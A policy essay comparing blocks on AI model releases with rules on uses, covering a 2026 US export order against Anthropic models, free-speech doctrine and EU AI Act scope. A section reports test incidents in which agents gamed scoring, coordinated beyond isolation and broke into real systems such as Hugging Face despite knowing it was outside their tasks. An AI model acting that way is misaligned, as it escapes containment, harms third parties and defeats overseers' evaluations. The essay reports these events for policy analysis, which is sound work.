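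The block binds only Calder, so a vaccine researcher can't go to prison for ignoring it. Calder can end the block by fixing the model, whereas a ban on a use would stay in force even if someone built a safer product. People who want a cover letter can still get one from the rival the same day.

Once Calder's model is gone, no model in the table does the researcher's work well. She may lawfully plan her experiment with AI, but that permission is of little use to her.

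When comparable tools are available, a block does less harm to honest users but also protects people less. If the rival's model were equally good at virology and equally easy to misuse, neither the researcher nor a terrorist would lose anything from the block. A block makes people safer only when it removes something that is hard to get elsewhere, and that is also when honest users lose the most. The exception is when a substitute has better safeguards. For example, a rival might offer its full model only to laboratories it has checked, so the researcher could still use it while a terrorist would be kept out.

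A single developer's lead may not last long. According to Lawfare, the UK AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even skeptical observers rated it close to the best public models of early 2026. If an authority blocked only Calder, the researcher might have to wait half a year for something similar.

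However, a testing duty applies to every developer the law covers. A rival's model with the same ability and no better safeguards would fail the same test, so the ability would stay off the regulated market until some developer learned to release it safely. If the standard required something impossible, such as safeguards that no user could ever get round, no model with that ability could ever be released. An indefinite block on every such model, with no exception for users the developer has checked, would restrict the researcher nearly as much as a ban on the use itself, though it wouldn't make her a criminal.

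An ordinary block removes every use of a model without prohibiting those uses, but that extreme block comes close to prohibiting them. Legislators can avoid the extreme by setting a standard that some developer could meet, and by letting known users have a model that isn't fit for the public.

### Eighteen days in June

An actual block took place in the United States in 2026, although no testing duty existed for it to enforce. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' ability to attack computers to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Agencies would also design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing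 it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less protected Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

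Lutnick's letter didn't bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The claim that losing a release removes every use was therefore true in June, for a technical reason. A developer that could check its customers' nationality would have kept many of them.

To explain the order, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a particular company that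 it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use.

Anthropic understood the reason differently. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and that the method consisted mostly of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Researchers at Amazon had found the method. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

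The two explanations don't fit together well. A jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to a spy in Moscow, but the order didn't restrict the criminal's access. Perhaps officials chose export law because it was the power they could use most quickly, and then had to describe the danger in terms that fit that law.

Anthropic objected that the block protected nobody. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. This is the table's case of an equally good rival. If Anthropic is right, the order did a lot of harm and gave almost no protection against that jailbreak. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests don't show whether Fable 5 could have done something worse for a more skilled attacker. The company also warned that recalling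 every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

In the same June 12 statement, it also said the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government has published little of its case. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their work together had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He allowed Mythos 5 to go to named organizations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). When he lifted the remaining controls on June 30, he said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible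 for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Fable 5 became available to everyone again on July 1. The less protected model had returned first, which makes sense because Commerce could read a list of the organizations that would have it, but no such list was possible for a public release.

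Anthropic was able to get the June block lifted. It trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Nobody had published a standard for ending the block, so it is hard to say which of these steps were necessary. Users lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks and then got a slightly more restrictive product, because the new filter flags harmless coding requests more often and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

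While the models were off, programmers could still legally use Opus 4.8 to look for flaws. Some customers were hit harder. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23. It argued that it had a contractual right to the model and that the order exceeded the export control statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

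Using export law also spread the burden beyond the developer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advises companies to check whether their software sends foreign employees' requests to either model, since they might have duties of their own. Because the order sorts people by nationality and may bind deployers, it is closer to a rule about use than a plain suspension would be, although it didn't forbid any activity.

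### A voluntary framework and the charge of licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Adam Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, cites these statements and argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

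He argues that officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without a statute. This is hard to check because the administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, as Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions*, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

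Lawyers had raised this possibility before the June letter. Ropes & Gray advised clients that classified tests and a review window "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Skadden's lawyers pointed out that the order sets no penalty for companies that don't take part, but that those companies might lose government contracts or a place among the trusted partners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

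Lutnick's letter didn't strictly contradict the executive order. Section 3(c) says only that *this section* doesn't authorize licensing, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick used one of those powers. But the disclaimer did little to protect developers, since one of them needed a license ten days after the president signed the order.

The charge seems right about late June. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just watched a competitor lose its two best models in an evening. The months since are harder to judge, because nobody outside the arrangement can read the framework, and no developer is known to have refused a request and suffered for it. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to the opposite risk, that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps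 if major developers decline to take part.

Conner also grants that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models. He objects to the secrecy and to who holds the power. He points out that the administration had been fighting Anthropic over a defense contract since February. He says that under secret rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, though he doesn't claim this has happened.

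Secrecy also weakens the case that a block differs from a ban. That case depends on the developer being able to fix the problem, but a developer can't fix a fault that officials won't describe, and can only keep proposing changes until they are satisfied.

### Whether access is an export

The June order may also have been unlawful under export law, which covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights (its trained parameters). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as a release. Under the Commerce Department's rules, potential access to a technology isn't a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

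Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's readable source code from the version that computers run. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version as an export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

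The difficulty wouldn't arise for a block under a new statute, because Congress could authorize it within constitutional limits. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval for AI models.

### Weights, speech and prior restraint

Under the First Amendment, courts are most suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops speech before anyone hears it instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a clearance law and a release block are both prior restraints.

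Most of the argument has been about weights. Source code can be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, but Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay from the same year about California's SB 1047, adds that no human writes weights or can read them, so they almost never express anyone's message. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they expect it to protect the algorithms behind a model and the text people write with it.

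A second essay in Lawfare instead argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they are built from expression and produce it. Courts would then apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means available. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that treating it otherwise would mean the government decides which answers AI may give.

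The point about weights seems sound, but the reason for blocking a model matters more than the nature of weights. If an official blocked a model because it criticized the president, the order would be an attack on speech even though he blocked a file of numbers. The SB 1047 essay accepts that a law against AI criticism of the government would be struck down. An official who blocks a model because it helps people make pathogens is concerned with what the model does.

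The essay predicts that courts will apply *intermediate scrutiny* to safety rules like that. The government then needs an important purpose unrelated to suppressing expression, and may burden speech no more than that purpose requires. The essay considers a developer that has to shelve its model because it can't stop the model from designing bioweapons. In the essay's view, the Constitution allows this, just as it allows a ban on fires in a dry summer, which isn't a rule about protest even though it keeps protesters from burning effigies for a while. If that view is right, American law already rejects the claim that removing every use means prohibiting each one.

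The closest precedent partly supports each side. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a government license under export rules to publish an encryption program. A federal trial court agreed with him that software could be speech. In 1999, an appeals court panel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint on his source code, but it did not rule on object code, the form that computers run, which is closer to model weights. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so, as Mark and Scher note, the opinion is not binding.

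The problem is most acute for open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. A block therefore has to come before release to do much good, but courts are most suspicious of blocks at that stage. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Supreme Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

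### Protections a clearance law would need

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A *classic* prior restraint forbids particular speech outright, and to justify it the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They put secrecy orders on AI research in this category. An *administrative* prior restraint is a licensing scheme, which courts can accept if its procedures are fair enough. They expect a law requiring clearance for models to count as administrative.

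The Supreme Court described fair procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state that made cinemas submit films to a board of censors. It held that the censor must, within a short fixed time, either license the film or go to court to stop it. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the reviewing court must decide promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court required less for permits that don't depend on content, such as those for large gatherings in a park. The city needed standards clear enough to guide its officials, and applicants needed access to a court.

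Nobody knows which case judges would apply to AI. A test of whether a model can break into power grids looks more like the park permit, while a test of whether its answers are politically balanced looks more like film censorship. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building the protections into any licensing scheme for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech.

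That is sensible, since most of the protections impose little burden. A careful law would set a published standard limited to dangerous abilities and require officials to give written reasons and meet a deadline. It would also give the developer a quick hearing before a judge and make the government prove the danger. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic almost none of these protections. They are needed more under the MONITOR Act's approval scheme than under a law that allows release first, because the model stays off the market during a dispute.

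The deadline is the protection that takes the most resources to provide. Under the rule for film censors, officials can't refuse permission by doing nothing. If the same rule applied to AI and CAISI ran out of time, the government would have to either allow the release or prove to a judge that the model was dangerous before anyone had finished testing it. A clearance law without enough testers could therefore fail in court, as well as fail to get models tested in time.

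These protections also matter in the case of the vaccine researcher and the model that nobody can fix. The July FRONTIER text limits suspensions to 90 days, so to keep the model blocked for years, an official would have to show about four times a year that it was still too dangerous to release. A use prohibition normally stays in force until a legislature repeals it.

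## Whether rules on uses could do the job instead

Some people think governments shouldn't make developers test their models. They would leave development mostly alone and rely on rules about what people do with AI, many of which already exist. They think it is a mistake to worry that testing duties might lead to rules on uses, because they consider those rules the better policy.

### Three cases for regulating uses

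*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says governments have long regulated technology "based on how it's used, not how it's made". If somebody attacks a neighbor with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell anyone how to make hammers. Perault says most harmful conduct is already illegal whether or not AI is involved, so prosecutors may need training and money more than new statutes. He also thinks rules on development would hurt startups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as large companies can, and would do nothing to hold criminals liable.

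Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, compares an AI model to an electric motor. In *Blenders versus bombs*, an essay against California's vetoed bill SB 1047, he says the same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, he argues, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. Ng would regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. In a statement to the US Senate, he listed goals for such rules, including safe medical devices, safe self-driving cars and underwriting software that doesn't discriminate.

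The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supplied the theory that Ng cites. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the attachment is a budget or malicious software. They therefore think the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, for example, they recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

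Perault would mostly punish people after they do harm. Ng would regulate finished products, so a company that builds a medical device on a rented model would have to make the device safe. Narayanan and Kapoor want better defenses, and they would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Only Ng's essay openly includes prohibitions, saying legislators could "even ban classes of applications, like certain types of munitions". His plan would therefore do little for someone who opposes testing duties because they fear use prohibitions.

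Their interests differ too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and benefits if rules on development stay light. Ng has a stake in several AI startups, according to *How should AI be regulated?*, an essay that compares him with Narayanan, whom it describes as a cautious skeptic. These interests are a reason to check the claim about startups carefully, though they don't refute the argument.

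The firm's position has also moved. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still puts punishing harmful uses first, but it suggests that Congress could direct a federal office to test for capabilities that threaten national security, such as help with biological attacks or the ability to evade human control. It would also have developers of the more powerful base models publish basic facts, such as who built the model and what it is for. Congress would lead on rules for development, while the states would deal with harmful uses.

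None of those facts is a test result. The roadmap also doesn't say that developers would have to submit their models for testing, or what would happen if a model did badly. Still, a firm that argued on its website in 2025 against regulating development now proposes a federal role in testing.

### How far safety depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor are clearly right about emails. Suppose a user asks Calder's model for a friendly message that tells a colleague about an urgent deadline and asks her to open an attachment. If one such request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, refusing them all would turn away 999 honest users for every fraudster, who could write the message himself. Testing can't make the model able to tell them apart, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

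They make the same point about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarize a real news story for somebody who meant to post it with a misleading comment. They cite research that found accurate but misleading posts did about 50 times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy.

Their argument about biological weapons is weaker. They say the information is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are getting materials, keeping cells alive and spreading the result. A test can account for both points. Calder's tenth test, for example, measured how much the model helped beyond what a search engine provided. To learn about the hard steps, testers could give volunteers a laboratory and a harmless organism and see how far they got with and without the model. Testers can't observe every situation in which people will use a model, but they can build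 some of the most important ones into the test.

The essay accepts some exceptions, such as AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The authors therefore consider it important to train models to refuse such requests. They first listed nonconsensual nudes as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the photo agreed. They still call refusing all nudes a worthwhile tradeoff, because a model loses little of its value by making no nudes, far less than it would by writing no emails.

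It seems, then, that a rule about models can make sense even when the harm depends on the use, as long as wrongful refusals do little harm compared with what the rule prevents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

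Narayanan and Kapoor want testing to continue. They say red-teaming can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, though it can't settle whether people can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". They want outsiders to lead the red-teaming. A developer that searches hard for a kind of misuse it can't prevent may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous product, so it is better off not finding out. This is a good argument for a duty to test, since a developer that would rather not know has little reason to invite outsiders who will test thoroughly.

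### Users whom punishment doesn't reach

Perault is right that the law already forbids most harmful uses. It is still fraud if a chatbot writes the letter, and still murder however the killer learned the method. These laws help a lot against ordinary crimes, because most people who might use AI to cheat an insurer have an address, a bank account and a job to lose, and a company that hosts a model can keep records that help the police. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is much easier to recognize a criminal from hundreds of questions than to judge each question as it arrives.

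A hammer is a poor comparison for AI. Someone who attacks people with a hammer has to stand next to them, can hurt only a few before being stopped, and will probably be found by the police. A gang that uses AI to attack hospitals may never enter the country where the patients are.

As with Calder, a penalty deters criminals only if its size times the chance of punishment exceeds the gain. Suppose the gang expects $1 million from an attack and the police catch one gang in 100. A fine would then have to exceed $100 million, which the gang doesn't have. Prison can make up the difference for some people. But if the gang lives in a country that won't extradite its members, the chance of punishment is close to zero and no penalty is large enough. Penalties also don't deter someone who expects to die in his own attack.

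The firm's roadmap warns that AI could strengthen attackers of this kind, including "nation-states, transnational cybercrime organizations, and lone wolves", and that people with little technical skill may soon carry out attacks that only the most sophisticated groups manage today. It argues that AI adds no new risk overall because it also helps defenders. That could be true of cyberattacks in the long run, though a hospital that hasn't installed the latest fix is vulnerable now. The argument is much less plausible for biology, because an attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while defenders need months to develop and distribute a vaccine.

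Punishment, like a lawsuit, comes too late to prevent a pandemic. Perault says correctly that rules on development won't change whether a criminal is held liable, but a testing duty is meant to make the criminal less likely to succeed.

### Who bears the cost

Most of the proposed duties exempt startups. SB 53's heavier requirements and the FRONTIER Act's independent verification apply only to developers with very large revenues. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model would usually not pay for any of this directly.

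Startups would still suffer if fear of liability led a large developer to stop publishing the open-weight models they build on. *How should AI be regulated?* credits this objection to the journalist Timothy Lee, who raised it against SB 1047. It is stronger than the objection about lawyers, but it applies mostly to laws that hold a developer liable for what strangers do with its model. A duty to test models and publish the results is less likely to deter developers from releasing open-weight models.

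Rules on uses can cost more than rules on developers because they apply to many more people. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever they used AI in decisions that could affect a person's access to things like jobs, loans or health care. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's software decides who sees the advertisement. By comparison, Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI.

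Perault wants to punish harm, whereas HB 1709 tried to prevent it by requiring paperwork. But a legislature that wants to prevent harm through rules on uses has to require something of users beforehand. There are far more users than developers, and they know much less about the model. Punishing users only afterwards avoids that burden, but it does nothing about those who can't be deterred.

### Break-ins that no user asked for

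All three arguments are mostly about people who misuse AI. In 2026, models did serious harm without anyone misusing them.

That July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. OpenAI intended to keep the AI agents, copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves, isolated from each other and from the internet.

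METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had nevertheless begun to communicate, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they worked together on ways to trick the automated scoring. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

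OpenAI chose the dates and questions the investigation covered, and the investigators spent only six days on site. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The exact numbers may therefore be off, but the main event isn't in doubt, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible.

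After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organizations' systems. A later search found a fourth, from January. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected. The table follows the assessment Anthropic published in September.

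| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite clear signs that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
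| An internal research model | Broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were partly at fault, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found that they had not tried to hide what they had done and had no goal beyond finishing the exercise. Anthropic has a reason to judge its own models gently, but its revised view was harsher, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports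 a similar case at Google, which said in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a test.

A rule against using AI to break into other people's computers would have left no user to punish for these attacks if it depended on the user's purpose. People at OpenAI and Anthropic had asked models to break into practice targets, which is legal and useful. Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face or on a security company. The models did the breaking in, and a court can't fine or imprison a model.

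A defender of rules on uses might reply that OpenAI was itself the user, since it ran the agents. A legislature could fine any company whose agents break into somebody else's system, whatever the company intended. But to avoid the fine, OpenAI would have to contain its agents and check that the containment worked, so the rule would mostly be a safety duty on developers. California is already trying something similar under older laws in its suit against OpenAI, which is also about how the company ran its tests.

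The reply works less well when an ordinary business runs the model. Suppose a bank rents Calder's model to look for flaws in its own software, and the model attacks another bank. The first bank gave a sensible instruction to a product it had no means of examining. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about misalignment in general, where a model pursues something its developer or user didn't want. Training produces the dangerous tendency, and the people who use the model can seldom detect or correct it. The model may even harm them, for example by defrauding them.

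The break-ins also show the limits of the claim that safety isn't a property of a model. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated exercise like the ones that went wrong. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in the same kinds of behavior about 30% of the time. The exercise was the same for each model, so the difference came from the models. But the test environment mattered too. Anthropic believes the real incidents wouldn't have happened if its partner's test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

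Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its makers didn't intend. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of large-scale reward hacking. People who cite the essay against every kind of testing duty claim more than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

The incidents also show a weakness in testing. Anthropic says the checks it ran before releasing its models gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. A duty to test would have caught the problem only if somebody had already thought of such an exercise. Anthropic now includes one in its tests before release, and a regulator could ask other developers to do the same.

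### Harm before release

A duty to test a model before release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins, because they happened during testing. It would never have applied to the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as an internal research prototype "never intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts its share at roughly 5% of the activity. He adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed several warnings before the attack.

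An unreleased model can do harm outside of testing too, because developers also use their models internally, for example to help build the next one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps a powerful model to itself and uses it to trade on the financial markets. They also worry about a developer using a misaligned model to monitor its own computer security or train new models, since the model's faults could spread to everything it works on. A law that applies only from release would not cover these models, because they are never offered to customers.

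People disagree about whether Europe's AI Act covers what developers do with a model before release. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 extends this to "product-oriented" testing, so a company can rely on the exemption even if it hopes to sell the result. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as copied in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before they market them. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have argued the exemption puts the summer's incidents beyond the Commission's powers.

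The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a software repository. That suggests the Commission already treats some accidents during testing as covered by the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

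Both sides could be partly right. Once a developer sells a model in Europe, the Commission can reasonably ask what risks the developer assessed while building it, because the duty to reduce systemic risk is hard to meet if it starts only on the day of sale. The Commission would therefore have a fairly good case over the Claude models that Anthropic went on to release. A case over OpenAI's prototype would be harder to make, because the company never sold it and says it never meant to.

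*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) offers another basis for applying the Act to unreleased models. It argues that a company puts a system into service, and so comes under the Act, when it builds a model into the system and uses that system in its own business, even if no outsider ever uses it. Systems built only for scientific research are exempt, but the paper calls that exemption narrow. On this reading, the Act would cover Calder if its European staff used an unreleased model to handle their accounts. The argument would help much less if Calder were only testing the model, because the paper accepts that testing before a model goes into service doesn't trigger the Act by itself.

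The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval. OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside the laboratory, so the phrase may not apply even though the agent attacked a real company. The Commission may have to decide this soon. It is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

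A new law could avoid the dispute by applying whether or not a company releases a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year developing advanced AI. The company's duties would then cover training, testing and internal use as well as sales. If Calder spent that much, a regulator could require it to show, before removing a model's safeguards, that its test environment was sealed.

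The drawback is that officials would have a say in experiments, most of which harm nobody, and Europe wrote its exemption to protect research. A narrower rule could apply only when a model is good at hacking and the developer runs it with its safeguards off. That rule would leave most research alone but would have covered both OpenAI's test and Anthropic's.

### Foreign open-weight models

Rules on developers work badly when the government has little power over the developer. A foreign company that sells subscriptions in a country has business there, so the government can threaten it with a fine or a block. A company that only posts its model's weights online may have no business there to threaten, and it can't recall the weights once they are released. Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are only months behind the frontier, so an ability that an American testing requirement keeps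 off the market may soon be available to download.

Many American businesses already use such models. The Republican chairs of two congressional committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated this use and found that Chinese open-weight models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, among the companies that used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

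The chairs propose barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairs expect that removing Chinese AI models will take years and cost billions of dollars if American companies come to depend on them.

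This rule applies to deployers, and here it is easier to enforce than a testing duty. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, can ignore an American testing law, but a Pentagon contractor can't easily ignore the terms of its contract. The rule doesn't strictly prohibit a use, because the contractor may do the same work with a different model.

A rule on uses would be hard to enforce outside government contracts. The chairs themselves found that much of the use is hard to track, since a company can run a downloaded model on its own computers or buy a product without knowing which model is inside. Enforcement through contracts also wouldn't stop a criminal who has no government contract. If somebody runs Kimi K3 at home to plan an attack, a government can use ordinary criminal law and the kind of defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. If they are right that materials and laboratory work are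 the hard part of making a biological weapon, checks by the companies that sell those materials would help whichever model the attacker used.

A ban based on a model's country of origin also doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. It would keep out a harmless Chinese model and let in a dangerous one from a friendly country. The chairs respond that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. That is a fair reason for extra caution in a power station, but a weaker one in an office that wants help taking inventory.

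Testing could make such a rule more precise. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3, remove its safeguards and test it without Moonshot's permission or cooperation. CAISI could do this soon after each new model appears and publish the results. The government could then decide which models contractors may use and for what work, and contractors could keep using any model that passed.

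## How drug, pesticide, chemical and car law connect tests to uses

A government that wants to decide which models its contractors may use for which work has to connect test results to uses. Other products raise the same difficulty. If a company tests a new drug on 500 adults with epilepsy, it learns how the drug affects such adults at the dose they took. It learns much less about how the drug affects children, and almost nothing about whether it relieves back pain. But once the drug is on sale, some people with back pain will want to try it.

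A product's *intended purpose* is the use its maker offers it for and the one testers judge it against. American law deals with other uses in at least four ways.

| Product | What the maker must do before selling it | If somebody uses it for something else | Closest rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Get approval for stated purposes | A doctor may prescribe it, but the maker may not promote that use | Clearance, as in the MONITOR Act |
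| Pesticide | Register it, with a label that officials review | The user breaks the law | A developer's terms of use, if breaking them were an offense |
| Chemical under a new-use rule | Notify the regulator | The manufacturer or processor must give notice first and wait | A new report on a substantially modified model, as in SB 53 |
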